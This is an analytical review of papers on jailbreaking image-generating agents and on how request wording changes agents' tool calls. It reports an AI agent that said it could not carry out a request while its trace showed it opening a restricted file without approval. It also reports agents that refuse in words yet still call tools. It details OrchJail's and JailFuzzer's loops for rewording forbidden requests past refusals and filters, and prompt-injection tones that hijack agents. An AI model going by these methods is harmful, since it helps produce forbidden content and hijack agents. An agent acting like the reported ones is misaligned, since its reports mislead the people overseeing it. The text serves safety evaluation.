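OrchJail's three targets work quite differently. *GenArtist* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4V as the planner and gives it a tool library with 18 entries, from drawing a whole scene to removing one object or changing its colour. The planner breaks the request into simple operations, runs one and checks the resulting picture. If a step fails, it tries another tool for the same job.

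In one example, the user asks for two white sheep on the left, a black goat in the middle and a white goat on the right. The first picture has errors, including a sheep of the wrong colour. The agent tries to recolour the sheep but fails. It replaces the sheep, but the new one is too small. It then removes the black sheep, adds a white one and adds the missing goat.

*LayerCraft* (Zhang, Li and Tai, 2025) has GPT-4o start with the background, then plan where each object should go and insert the objects one by one, from farthest to nearest. *CREA* (Venkatesh, Dunlop and Yanardag, 2025) divides the work among five roles, all played by GPT-4o. One of them, the critic, rates the picture from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as originality. If an edited picture scores below 24 out of 30, the agents revise the instructions and edit it again, for up to three rounds.

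Newer agents also plan in steps. The planner in *FolioWeaver* (2026) lists the layers of a picture, with their positions and order, before any tool draws them. *CanvasAgent* (2026) trains its model on examples of tool chains, such as locating an object, outlining it and cutting it out. The paper warns that better editing could also help people make deceptive or harmful pictures.

A service with a single image model can check the prompt, the finished picture or both. In an agent, the planner may refuse a request, and each tool may have its own filter. Chen and colleagues argue that usually nothing checks the whole chain, so steps that each look harmless may produce a forbidden picture. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark, tests a related risk in which the user builds up to a harmful picture over four requests, whereas in OrchJail a single request triggers the whole chain.

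### JailFuzzer, the forerunner

*Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2024) presents JailFuzzer, OrchJail's closest relative, which uses two agents to attack a single image model rather than an agent. The first agent looks at the returned picture to tell whether a filter blocked the request. If so, it retrieves the five most similar prompts that have worked before, describes what they have in common and writes several new versions of the request. The second agent reads ten earlier successes and ten failures, imitates the filter and picks the version most likely to pass. JailFuzzer sends only that version to the image model, which reduces the number of queries.

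The new wording may have lost the original meaning, so JailFuzzer compares the picture with the original request using CLIP, a model that turns text and pictures into lists of numbers. It counts a success only if the cosine similarity between the two lists is at least 0.26. The earlier attack *SneakyPrompt* (2023) also compares the picture with the original request.

JailFuzzer got past most filters on three versions of Stable Diffusion for every prompt tested. It succeeded on 82% to 90% of prompts against a classifier that reads the request, and on about 80% against the commercial model DALL·E 3. Dong and colleagues also ran a harmless version of the experiment, using a filter that blocks pictures of cats and dogs, and succeeded on 94% to 97% of prompts.

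In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, adding a memory of stored examples raised the success rate from 81.65% to 100% and cut the average number of queries from 12.11 to 7.04. But when the first agent read 20 earlier successes instead of five, the success rate fell to about 50%. Dong and colleagues attribute this drop to the long input, which overloaded the small model they used.

### OrchJail's loop

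JailFuzzer treats its target as a device that turns one prompt into one picture. OrchJail also looks at what happens in between. Chen and colleagues write the agent's response to a prompt p as

(ρ(p), I(p), τ(p)) ← A(p),

where ρ is 1 if the agent refuses and 0 otherwise, I is the finished picture and τ is the tool-call trace. Chen and colleagues call this a black-box setting, but the attacker can read the trace, which makes it closer to grey-box testing. A service that hides its tool calls would not allow the attack in this form.

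The search begins with a set of forbidden requests, called target prompts, and proceeds as follows:

1. A language model reads the list of the agent's tools and rewrites each target prompt so that it is more likely to set off several tool calls.
2. The fuzzer sends the prompt to the agent and checks the result.
3. If the agent refused, a language model rewrites the prompt to make acceptance more likely. If the agent made a picture that does not match closely enough, the model rewrites the prompt to bring the picture closer to the target.
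4. Each rewrite yields three candidates. The model scores them, and the fuzzer sends the best one to the agent.
5. When an attack succeeds, the fuzzer stores the prompt with an explanation of the trace. Later rewrites and scores draw on the three stored prompts most similar to the current one.

None of the target prompts worked in their original wording, and about 5% to 7% worked after the first rewrite, depending on the agent. Nearly all of OrchJail's successes therefore come from the later steps.

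LLaVA-1.5-13B, a small open model from 2023, does the rewriting, scoring and explaining. Chen and colleagues avoided stronger models because safeguards would make those models refuse the material.

### From a trace to an explanation

A raw trace contains many details that matter only for one picture, so OrchJail first uses fixed text-matching rules to reduce the trace to three kinds of pattern. The plan is the order of the main operations, such as generate, add, edit. The schedule describes the individual steps that carry out each operation. The tool choice records which tool the agent used when several would have worked.

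An image-generating agent might receive the harmless request "A walled garden in spring with a bench under an apple tree. The bench is blue, and a cat is asleep on it." It might draw the garden, the tree and a bench with a tool that accepts a layout, then recolour the bench with an editing tool and add the cat with a third tool.

A language model now receives the request and the summary of the trace. For each pattern, it names a span of the request, meaning a run of consecutive words, and gives a reason for linking the two. The result is a list of triples:

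| Level | Pattern | Span of the request | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Generate, edit, add | "The bench is blue, and a cat is asleep on it" | These details come after the general scene |
| Schedule | A separate step for the cat | "a cat is asleep on it" | The cat is an extra object with a stated place |
| Tool choice | Layout-based generator | "a bench under an apple tree" | The request says where one object is relative to another |
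| Tool choice | Editing tool for colour | "The bench is blue" | The colour belongs to an object already in the picture |

If the tester later wants a picture of a balcony with a parrot on a chair, the fuzzer may retrieve the garden record. The model that rewrites the balcony request then has an example to imitate and a description of which words seemed to go with which tool calls.

The same record informs the choice among candidates. The model gives each candidate p′ three scores from 0 to 1, and the fuzzer adds them:

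S(p′) = S_bypass + S_drift + S_orch.

The first score estimates the chance that the agent will accept the request. The second is high when the candidate keeps the meaning of the target prompt, so a high "drift" score means little drift. The third estimates how likely the candidate is to produce the kinds of tool chain seen in earlier successes.

Suppose one rewording of the garden request leaves out the cat and scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4, a total of 1.6. Another keeps the cat and scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, a total of 2.1, so the fuzzer sends the second. But the fuzzer can still send a candidate that has lost most of the original meaning if the other two scores are high enough, because all three have equal weight.

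### Results on three agents

The 100 target prompts come from *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (2023), which introduced an attack called DACA. They cover violence, gore, illegal activities, discrimination and pornography, with about 20 prompts for each. Chen and colleagues compared OrchJail with DACA, SneakyPrompt, JailFuzzer and a fourth attack, Ring-A-Bell, all originally made for single image models. The success rates are the share of target prompts for which a method found a working attack within its query budget:

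| Method | GenArtist | CREA | LayerCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 46.77% | 42.48% | 69.94% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 49.62% | 46.09% | 72.49% |
| SneakyPrompt | 57.12% | 52.39% | 78.94% |
| JailFuzzer | 63.48% | 56.10% | 82.18% |
| OrchJail | 72.63% | 66.27% | 91.68% |

OrchJail's success rate is 9 to 10 points higher than JailFuzzer's on every agent. But even the weakest of the older attacks, which ignore tool chains, succeeds on more than 40% of prompts against every agent and on about 70% against LayerCraft. An attacker who knows nothing about these agents' tools can therefore exploit most of their weakness.

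The figures for the older attacks may also be a little low. To make the comparison fair, Chen and colleagues ran DACA and JailFuzzer with the same LLaVA model as OrchJail. DACA's original tests used six other language models, including GPT-4, and using a weaker model may well have hurt its performance.

It is hard to tell how much of OrchJail's lead is due to chance, because the paper reports neither the number of runs nor the spread between them. A single run on 100 prompts can only produce whole percentages, and no average of ten or fewer such runs comes to 66.27%, so it is unclear what the decimals represent. If each rate came from about 100 independent trials, the standard error of the nine-point gap on GenArtist would be between six and seven points, so a gap of that size on one agent could easily be due to chance. Similar gaps on all three agents make chance a less likely explanation,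 though all three tests used the same target prompts.

The next table compares the two fuzzers' query counts and re-use rates. The re-use rate is the share of successful prompts that worked again when Chen and colleagues sent them a second time:

| Measure | GenArtist | CREA | LayerCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, JailFuzzer | 13.86 | 15.17 | 8.86 |
| Queries, OrchJail | 12.15 | 13.73 | 7.23 |
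| Re-use, JailFuzzer | 93.20% | 69.84% | 100% |
| Re-use, OrchJail | 96.26% | 79.11% | 100% |

OrchJail saves about one and a half queries per attack. Venkatesh and colleagues report that a full run of CREA takes three to five minutes, so fewer queries help. However, the query count leaves out the extra work of scoring candidates and explaining traces, and the saving is small compared with the usual variation. In JailFuzzer's tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average was 7.04 queries, with a standard deviation of 9.27.

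The re-use rates hint at which safeguards the attacks got past. When Dong and colleagues tested JailFuzzer against filters that check only the prompt, successful prompts always worked again because such filters produce the same result for the same text. Against filters that check the image, only about 50% to 70% worked again, since each run generates a different image. OrchJail's re-use rates on GenArtist and LayerCraft resemble those for prompt-only filters, so the safeguards on those two agents probably depended much more on the text than on the finished image. A planner that refuses only some of the time would make this inference less certain.

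The results provide less evidence on whether harmless steps combined to produce harm. The appendix shows one successful case each for violence, gore, illegal activity and discrimination, and describes every step as seemingly benign. The paper does not report how many of the other successes fit that description, or whether the same prompts would also have worked on a single image model.

### Are the explanations causal?

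Chen and colleagues call the stored triples "causal knowledge". The causal effect of wording is the change in the probability of a tool call when only the wording changes. To measure it in the garden example, a tester would run the request many times with and without the words "The bench is blue" and compare how often the agent called the colour-editing tool. OrchJail does not make this comparison. It gives a language model one prompt and one trace and has it judge which words probably go with which tool calls.

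The instructions to that model are worded more cautiously than the paper. They include "Do NOT claim true causality" and a request for phrases such as "is likely associated with". In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues use a better name for the step, "attribution reasoning".

The three agents' designs give further reason for doubt, because much of a tool chain does not come from the user's wording. LayerCraft is built to make the background before it inserts objects. A language model asked to explain that order can always point to words about the background in the prompt, but the order would have been the same without them. CREA edits a picture again when its critic gives a low score, so the number of edits depends partly on how the first picture turned out.

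GenArtist also corrects the first tool's mistakes. In the sheep example, the agent called an editing tool because the generator had drawn a sheep in the wrong colour. If the generator had got it right, the same request would have led to a shorter chain. The garden bench edit similarly required both the words "The bench is blue" and a brown bench to correct. The explaining model receives only the request and the summary of the trace, so it is likely to attribute the edit entirely to those words.

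OrchJail also explains only its successful attacks. If it wrongly attributed part of a success to the words "in spring", the record would not show that those words were just as common in failed requests.

The best evidence that the explanations are useful is an experiment in which Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system:

- **Without the first rewrite**, the success rate fell slightly and the search needed more queries.
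- **Without the trace summaries and explanations**, the success rate was the lowest of the three reduced versions, and the search again needed more queries.
- **Without scoring**, the fuzzer picked candidates at random and needed the most queries.

The second result shows that the summaries, the explanations, or both help the search, but the experiment removed them together, so their effects can't be separated. A summary of the successful chain might help almost as much without explanations. Even wrong explanations could help if they led the model to copy features of successful prompts that it would otherwise have overlooked. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in a chart, without error bars.

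The comparison with JailFuzzer also leaves the cause of OrchJail's lead unclear, because OrchJail makes three changes at once. Both methods ask a model why earlier prompts succeeded, but OrchJail also shows the model a trace, adds a score for the expected tool chain, and rewrites the target prompts with the agent's tools in mind.

Tool choice may not be the most valuable part of the attack record. If it were, OrchJail should gain most on GenArtist, the only one of the three agents with a large set of tools to choose from. LayerCraft relies mainly on one image model with different add-ons, and CREA on an image generator and an editing model. But OrchJail's lead over JailFuzzer is smallest on GenArtist, at 9.15 points, compared with 9.50 on LayerCraft and 10.17 on CREA.

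### What counted as a success

The success rates depend on an automatic test with two conditions. The agent must return a picture, and the picture must match the prompt closely enough according to CLIP. In Chen and colleagues' notation, with θ as the threshold, an attack succeeds when

ρ(p) = 0 and cos(φ_text(p), φ_img(I(p))) ≥ θ,

where the two φ functions are CLIP's conversions of text and pictures into numbers.

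The problem with the second condition is that p stands for the prompt the fuzzer has just tried, whereas JailFuzzer and SneakyPrompt use the original target prompt here. Suppose the target is the garden with a cat asleep on the bench, and the fuzzer's latest prompt asks only for a garden with a bench. If the agent draws exactly that, the picture closely matches the latest prompt, so the attack counts as a success even though there is no cat.

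This may be a notation error. Chen and colleagues say elsewhere that the picture must match the original target, and both the drift score and the second kind of rewrite push the search toward a match. If the experiments used the formula as printed, however, the success rates include an unknown number of harmless pictures. The comparison would also favor methods whose prompts move further from the target, because they would get more false successes.

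The paper also reports the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of pictures differ overall and could reveal a problem of this kind. Chen and colleagues compared each method's pictures with 500 that Stable Diffusion had made from the target prompts without a safety filter. OrchJail had the lowest FID on all three agents, which suggests that its prompts drift less than those of the other methods.

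The distances differ a lot between agents, though. OrchJail scored about 156 on GenArtist and 161 on CREA, but 241 on LayerCraft, where it had its highest success rate. The image generator does not obviously explain the difference, since CREA and LayerCraft were both built on FLUX.1-dev. Some of the successful LayerCraft images may contain less of the forbidden content, or the agent's layered method may give its images a different look.

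Comparing the picture with the original target would still not prove that it was harmful, because CLIP measures general resemblance. A picture can share the setting, people and style of a forbidden request but leave out what made it forbidden. Dong and colleagues faced this problem when they tested JailFuzzer on defences that make a model draw a safe version of a harmful request. The safe pictures could pass the similarity test, so the researchers added two harmful-content classifiers for these defences. OrchJail's success test has no such check, and the paper and its appendix report no human judgement of the pictures.

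The threshold θ also matters, but Chen and colleagues describe it only as "empirical" and do not give its value. When Dong and colleagues raised JailFuzzer's threshold from 0.26 to 0.30, its success rate fell from 100% to 90.82% and the average number of queries rose from 7.04 to 23.16. A small change in θ could therefore shift OrchJail's success rates and query counts by more than its lead over JailFuzzer.

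### Defences that read the prompt

Chen and colleagues also tested OrchJail on GenArtist with two defences borrowed from work on chat models. The first rejects prompts with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns a low probability, such as a string of garbled words. OrchJail's success rate stayed at 72.63%, and the average number of queries rose from 12.15 to 13.05. The second, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes characters in them, and uses the majority result. Its three versions lowered the success rate only to between 69.03% and 70.86%, but raised the number of queries needed to between 15 and 17.

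These defences work best against attacks that rely on odd or fragile text. OrchJail generates ordinary sentences, so its resistance is unsurprising. The earlier JailFuzzer also generates fluent prompts, and it kept a success rate of 88% or more against the same defences on Stable Diffusion.

Chen and colleagues support the claim of fluency with a table of perplexities in which OrchJail has the lowest value on every agent. However, nine of the table's 15 values are identical, to two decimal places, to values that Dong and colleagues had already published for attacks on other image models. In four of those nine cases, the earlier value was for a different attack method. Chen and colleagues do not explain the overlap, and until someone does, the table is not good evidence about OrchJail's prompts. The overlap is also another reason to repeat the main results independently.

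Neither defence examines the tool chain or the finished picture, although the paper argues mainly that the danger comes from how the steps combine. The tests therefore do not show how well OrchJail would work against a defence that checks the whole chain.

They also leave out defences that try to identify the actual request in a long prompt. In *Finding a Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Cooper, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2024) have a model summarise the prompt before a classifier judges it, so that harmless padding is less likely to hide the request. On 940 prompts, some of them disguised with DACA's method, summarising improved the classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, by 31%. The best version reached 98%. But those prompts came from a fixed collection, and OrchJail would revise its prompts in response to each refusal.

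## Measuring how wording changes tool use

OrchJail relies on a language model to judge which words led to which tool calls, but a tester can measure the causal effect of wording by experiment. For two wordings, w₁ and w₀, of the same task t, with the same tools and environment e,

effect = P(call | w₁, t, e) − P(call | w₀, t, e).

Suppose a user asks the picnic agent to add the forecast to her calendar entry. A tester wants to know whether adding "I'm in a hurry" to the request makes the agent less likely to read the entry before changing it. The tester runs each wording 100 times, restoring the same dummy calendar before every run. The agent reads the entry first in 62 runs with the plain wording and 48 with the hurried one. The estimated effect is −14 points with a standard error of about 7 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −28 points to zero. Reducing the standard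 error to 2.5 points, enough to detect a five-point effect, would take about 800 runs of each wording.

The effect can also differ between tasks. If the hurried wording makes the agent skip the check on some tasks and prompts it to check on others, the average effect may be zero even though the wording changes what the agent does on every task. Experiments therefore need many tasks as well as many runs.

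### What a store of successes leaves out

A collection of successful attacks cannot supply either probability, because it contains no failures. Suppose an archive holds 100 requests that got the agent to change the right picnic entry, and 80 of them mention the date. Whether the date helped depends on the 900 requests that failed and that nobody stored:

| Failures that mention the date | Success rate with the date | Success rate without it |
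|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18.2% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 95% | 8.6% | 30.8% |

If 80% of the failures also mention the date, mentioning it has no demonstrated effect. But the same archive could also result if requests that mention the date succeeded five times as often as the others, or less than a third as often.

Keeping the failures solves only part of the problem, because a fuzzer does not choose its wordings at random. Once a request with a date has worked, its variants inherit the date along with other features that may have made it work, such as a clear description of the change. Requests with dates will then succeed more often even if the date has no effect. Dates can also appear to reduce success if a mutator adds them mainly to requests that keep failing. *T-MAP*'s tool-call graph counts failures as well as successes, but its counts come from a search of this kind. A tester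 can avoid the problem by running every request both with and without a date.

### Two identical tools with different descriptions

Different wordings are easiest to compare in a tool's description. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 test cases, each with a user's request and the one tool it needed. They added a second tool that did exactly the same thing and edited only its description.

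Even when the two tools had identical descriptions, the models' choices were far from even. GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B never used the second correctly. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every case in both orders, so that each description came first half the time.

They then added one sentence to a tool's description, claiming that the tool was the most effective and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. Qwen2.5-7B's ratio was similar.

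The ratio makes the effect look larger than it is, because the edited tool gains uses that the other tool loses. With identical descriptions, each tool would have averaged about 47% across both orders with GPT-4.1, so the sentence raised the edited tool's use by about 31 percentage points. It hardly changed how often GPT-4.1 used at least one of the tools correctly (81.0% with identical descriptions, 78.9% with the edit). The experiment measures which of two suitable tools the model picks, and gives little information about whether wording can make a model call a tool it would otherwise not call.

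Some edits worked on only one model. When a description named Google as the developer, GPT-4.1 used the tool correctly in 66.7% of cases, compared with 46.5% for the original. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 37.4% and 37.6%. The assertive sentence worked across a wider set of ten models, with average rates of 81.8% for the edited tool and 7.3% for the original.

### Eight versions of one request

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, varied the user's request and recorded whether the agent called a tool. The agent's only tool fetched a web page, and every version of a request included the same page address, so the agent never had to search or choose a source. It decided whether to fetch the page before seeing its contents.

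The requests came from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful tasks. Of the 296 tasks in the study, 147 could be split into a topic, an operation (what the user wants done) and a phrase that asks for detail, which the paper calls specificity. GPT-4o rewrote these 147 tasks by replacing the topic or the operation with something neutral, deleting the request for detail, or combining these changes. Including the original, this gave eight versions of each task. Seven open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters ran every version.

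A harmless request of the same shape would be "Using this page, plan a walking route through the botanical garden, turn by turn." The topic is the botanical garden, the operation is planning a walking route, and "turn by turn" asks for detail. Let A, B and C stand for topic, operation and specificity, each equal to 1 if the original part is present and 0 otherwise, and let ρ(A, B, C) be the share of requests on which the agent calls the tool. The main effect of the operation is

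β_B = ¼ Σ [ρ(A, 1, C) − ρ(A, 0, C)],

where the sum runs over the four combinations of A and C. With made-up rates for requests like the garden one, the calculation looks like this:

| Other original parts | Neutral operation | Original operation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 70% | 20 |
| Topic | 54% | 78% | 24 |
| Specificity | 52% | 76% | 24 |
| Both | 60% | 88% | 28 |

The average difference is 24 points. The same eight rates give a main effect of 8 points for the topic and 6 for specificity, so every run contributes to all three estimates. The operation's effect also depends on the topic, which is called an interaction. The operation adds 22 points on average when the topic is neutral and 26 when the topic is the botanical garden.

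On the harmful requests, the original operation made calls less likely. These are the averages over the seven models:

| Other original parts | Neutral operation | Original operation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 86.3% | 74.0% | 12.3 |
| Topic | 84.8% | 66.3% | 18.5 |
| Specificity | 83.3% | 70.6% | 12.7 |
| Both | 81.6% | 48.8% | 32.8 |

The average drop is 19 points, so the formula gives a main effect of −19. Nawal and colleagues report it as a positive number, the rise in calls when the operation becomes neutral. On the same scale, topic has an effect of 8 points and specificity has an effect of 7.

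The topic, the operation and the request for detail interact strongly, which the averages don't show. When the operation is neutral, a harmful topic lowers the call rate by less than two points. When the operation is harmful, a harmful topic lowers the call rate by 7.7 points without the request for detail and by 21.8 points with it. These models often declined to fetch the page when the topic and operation were both harmful and the prompt asked for detail, and much less often when any one of these conditions was missing.

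The operation's effect also varies greatly between models:

| Model | Rise in calls when the operation is neutral |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −6.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 2.6 |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.1 |

The two smallest figures come from models with little room to change in the expected direction. Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.5% of the requests in which every part was neutral, and Mistral-Nemo-12B called it on at least 95.9% of requests in every version. The 19-point average therefore depends heavily on which models were sampled.

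Three closed models showed the same leading role for the operation. These main effects follow from the paper's call rates for the eight versions:

| Model | Operation | Topic | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 14 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 | 17 | 12 |

GPT-4.1's figures also depend mostly on whether the request is complete. It fetched the page for 46.9% of complete requests and for at least 77.9% of requests in every other version.

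### When the meaning changes too

The replacements change the task as well as the wording, so none of these figures measures the effect of wording alone. An agent asked to describe the botanical garden has a different task from one asked to plan a route through it. On the harmful requests, the 19 points may largely reflect models recognising a harmful task, which is what a developer wants them to do. The replacements can also make a request vaguer or less natural, as in "Describe the botanical garden, turn by turn". Nawal and colleagues accept that their design cannot separate these explanations, and they recommend further tests with human-written pairs of requests that differ in only one respect.

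Checks by Nawal and colleagues rule out some simpler explanations, including that the harmful topic alone reduced tool calls. They kept the address and the topic but changed the goal to something protective or educational. Six of the seven models then called the tool on at least 99.7% of requests. Mistral-7B did so on 33.4%, in line with its generally low rate of tool calls.

Errors in splitting the requests do not explain the result either. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed 134 of the splits and accepted all three parts in 86. On those 86 requests, the operation still had an effect of 19.1 points (95% confidence interval 15.3 to 23.0).

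In one experiment, Nawal and colleagues kept the user's request the same but added a safety warning to the system prompt and discouraged unsafe calls in the tool's description. Across six models, the average rate of tool calls on harmful requests fell from 57.4% to 43.2%. The change ranged from a fall of 35.8 percentage points with Hermes-3 to a rise of 2.4 with Qwen2.5-7B. The added text changed the models' instructions as well as the wording.

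### Six ways to ask in Korean

Kim (2026), in *Same Intent, Different Actions*, kept the task fixed and varied the wording of the request. The requests were in Korean, which suits the study because its grammar marks politeness and social rank. Kim adapted 52 task families from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks. Each family has a harmful request and a harmless one on a related subject, and each request comes in six forms. The neutral form is the request alone. The other five begin with a fixed opening that is polite, is indirect, cites a superior's orders, stresses urgency, or offers to take responsibility.

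Three sizes of the open model Qwen3 ran every request three times in simulated environments, with up to four tool calls per run. A run counted as unsafe if the tool calls broke a rule set beforehand for that environment. When the models had no tools, Kim's automatic check of their written replies found no unsafe response in any form. With tools, these shares of the runs on harmful requests were unsafe:

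| Form of the request | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.0% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Polite | 1.9% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Indirect | 1.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Authority | 1.9% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Urgency | 5.8% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
| Taking responsibility | 0.6% | 4.5% | 6.4% |

Urgency had the highest rate on all three models, but two other things changed along with the tone. For harmful requests, the environment information given to the agent included a label naming the form of the request. The agent could have reacted to this label instead of the wording, and Kim states that the design does not separate the two. The urgent opening also told the agent to postpone procedural checks, and the authority opening told it to proceed without further confirmation. An agent that skips a check after such an instruction may be responding to the instruction rather than the tone.

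Kim ran a second experiment to deal with the instruction. New versions of the urgent and authority openings asked the agent to keep to the necessary procedures, and each had a neutral opening of similar length for comparison. Kim describes no matching control for the label. The unsafe rates for urgency were:

| Model | Urgent opening, no instruction to skip checks | Matched neutral opening |
|---|---|---|
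| Qwen3-8B | 7.7% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.3% | 6.4% |

The urgent opening still has a higher rate than its own control each time, but the gaps are small. With Qwen3-32B, the neutral opening that Kim matched to the authority version had a rate of 9.0%, higher than the urgent opening's. Two neutral openings differed by 2.6 points, more than the 1.9 points between the urgent opening and its control. With only one fixed opening per form, we can't tell whether urgency in general has an effect or only that particular sentence does.

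The form of the request mattered far more for harmless tasks. Qwen3-8B completed 11.5% of them with the neutral form and 94.2% when the user offered to take responsibility. Kim mentions the label only for harmful requests, so this comparison may be cleaner. However, the user also promised to handle the records and reports, which may have changed how the agent interpreted the task. The form also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3-32B did best with neutral requests, but Qwen3-8B did best on average over the six forms.

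### Why six tasks against two settle nothing

Because each task appears in both forms, a tester can compare the forms task by task. This removes the effect of differences in task difficulty, which is often larger than the effect of the wording. A simple method is the sign test, in which the tester leaves out tasks where the two rates are tied and counts how many of the rest had a higher rate with each form. If the wording had no effect, either form would be equally likely to have the higher rate on each of those tasks.

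Suppose a tester gives the picnic agent 52 harmless calendar tasks, each with a calm and a hurried wording. The agent skips the check equally often on 44 of them, more often with the hurried wording on six, and more often with the calm wording on two. Three times as many tasks favour the suspicion as contradict it. But the chance of at least six heads in eight tosses is

(28 + 8 + 1) / 2⁸ = 37/256 ≈ 0.145.

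A result of two against six would have been just as surprising, so the tester doubles this figure and gets p = 0.29. If the wording had no effect, 29% of such experiments would produce a split at least this uneven. Even seven against one would give p = 0.07. For a sign test to give p below 0.05, there must be at least six tasks that are not ties, and if there are only six, all must point the same way.

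Kim's tests had few such tasks to work with:

| Urgent against matched neutral opening | Tasks with more unsafe runs when urgent | Tasks with fewer | Ties | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 0 | 49 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 | 0 | 49 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 | 4 | 42 | 0.75 |

With only three untied tasks, the first two tests could not have reached p = 0.05, so the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that urgency has no effect. In the authority comparisons, all six of Qwen3-14B's untied tasks differed in the same direction (p = 0.031). This was the lowest p-value of six tests, and multiplying it by six, a common correction for multiple tests, gives 0.19.

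Varying the wording may still help find unsafe tasks, even if no form is worse on average. With Qwen3-32B in the second experiment, the authority opening without the instruction to skip confirmation exposed 12 unsafe tasks out of 52, and the other three openings exposed nine more. However, using four openings also takes four times as many runs, and more runs with the first opening might have exposed some of those nine. Kim leaves a comparison with equal numbers of runs to later work.

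### The tone of planted instructions

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) found larger differences. In each of its 20 scenarios, a tool's result contained planted instructions, and their tone varied while the attacker's goal stayed the same. An attack succeeded if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the arguments of a tool call that takes an action. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 5 scenarios when the instructions were plain, 12 when they claimed authority and 15 when they assigned the agent a new role.

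Rashidi compared the other tones only with authority and found no significant difference, the closest being authority against plain (p = 0.054). The widest gap is between the role wording, which succeeded in 15 scenarios, and the plain wording, which succeeded in 5. The paper does not give a paired test for these two, but from the totals, p would be between 0.002, if role succeeded in every scenario where plain did (a split of 10 to 0), and 0.04, if they succeeded in entirely different scenarios (15 to 5). Both figures overstate the evidence because this pair was picked after seeing the results. Tone probably did matter for this model, but one run per scenario gives only a rough idea of how much.

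Wording can affect an agent only if the agent reads it. In these tests the planted text was in the first tool result. When Rashidi moved the authority version to the second result, its success rate fell from 60% to 20%, mainly because the agent finished 13 of the 20 tasks before reaching that result. Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out the authority version at any position, so a tester could not have used that model to measure how much less effective another tone was.

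### Refusing in words and calling anyway

An experiment on wording may give a different picture depending on whether it counts calls, harmful replies or refusals. Nawal and colleagues measured all three on the full set of 296 harmful requests. The overall chance of a harmful reply has two parts:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call).

Mistral-7B seems the safest of the seven models if one counts only calls, since it fetched the page for 7.8% of the harmful requests. But it answered many of the others from memory, and 64.5% of its replies without a call were harmful. Its overall rate was 67.2%, the third highest:

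| Model | Called the tool | Harmful reply after a call | Harmful reply overall | Calls with a written refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 68.7% | 42.6% | 27.5% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 76.8% | 69.6% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 60.1% | 42.2% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 51.1% | 32.8% | 23.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 100.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 86.8% | 78.7% | 46.6% |
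| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 78.2% | 55.7% | 43.2% |

On average, 74.5% of replies after a call were harmful. Replies without a call added 11.2 percentage points to the average overall rate, mostly because of Mistral-7B. Without that model, they would have added about three points. The three closed models fetched the page for 21% to 44% of the harmful requests, and 36.5% to 77.9% of their replies after a call were harmful.

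These rates depend on the score at which a reply counts as harmful. The judge model, GPT-4o, scored replies from 1 to 5, and a 3 counted as harmful even though the scoring guide describes such a reply as "not glaringly inappropriate". With a threshold of 4, the average after a call falls from 74.5% to 59.5%. The rates also measure harm in the reply rather than in the call itself. Fetching a page changes nothing in the outside world, and an agent might have a good reason to read a page before refusing. The results therefore do not show how often the same models would send a message or make a payment.

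The last column of the table covers calls made with a refusal in the same turn. Across all seven models, the agent refused in words in 33.6% of its tool calls for harmful requests. A tester who read only the words would have counted these cases as safe. Some of these refusals were also followed by a harmful reply once the page arrived. Mistral-Nemo-12B wrote a refusal alongside 46.6% of its calls, but 86.8% of its calls led to a harmful reply, so at least a third of its calls must have involved both.

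Kim found a similar mismatch with tools that do more than read a public page. In one run, Qwen3-8B replied that it could not carry out the request, but the tool-call trace showed that it had asked for approval, created an audit log and opened a restricted file without the required approval.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in words can also reduce how often it calls a tool for them, so refusals and tool calls are not entirely separate. Nawal and colleagues trained each of three models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless ones paired with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tool calls. The share of harmful requests on which the model called the tool fell from 89.9% to 28.4% for Mistral-Nemo-12B, from 84.5% to 29.7% for Hermes-3, and from 70.3% to 50.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. All three models still called it on at least 94.9% of harmless requests.

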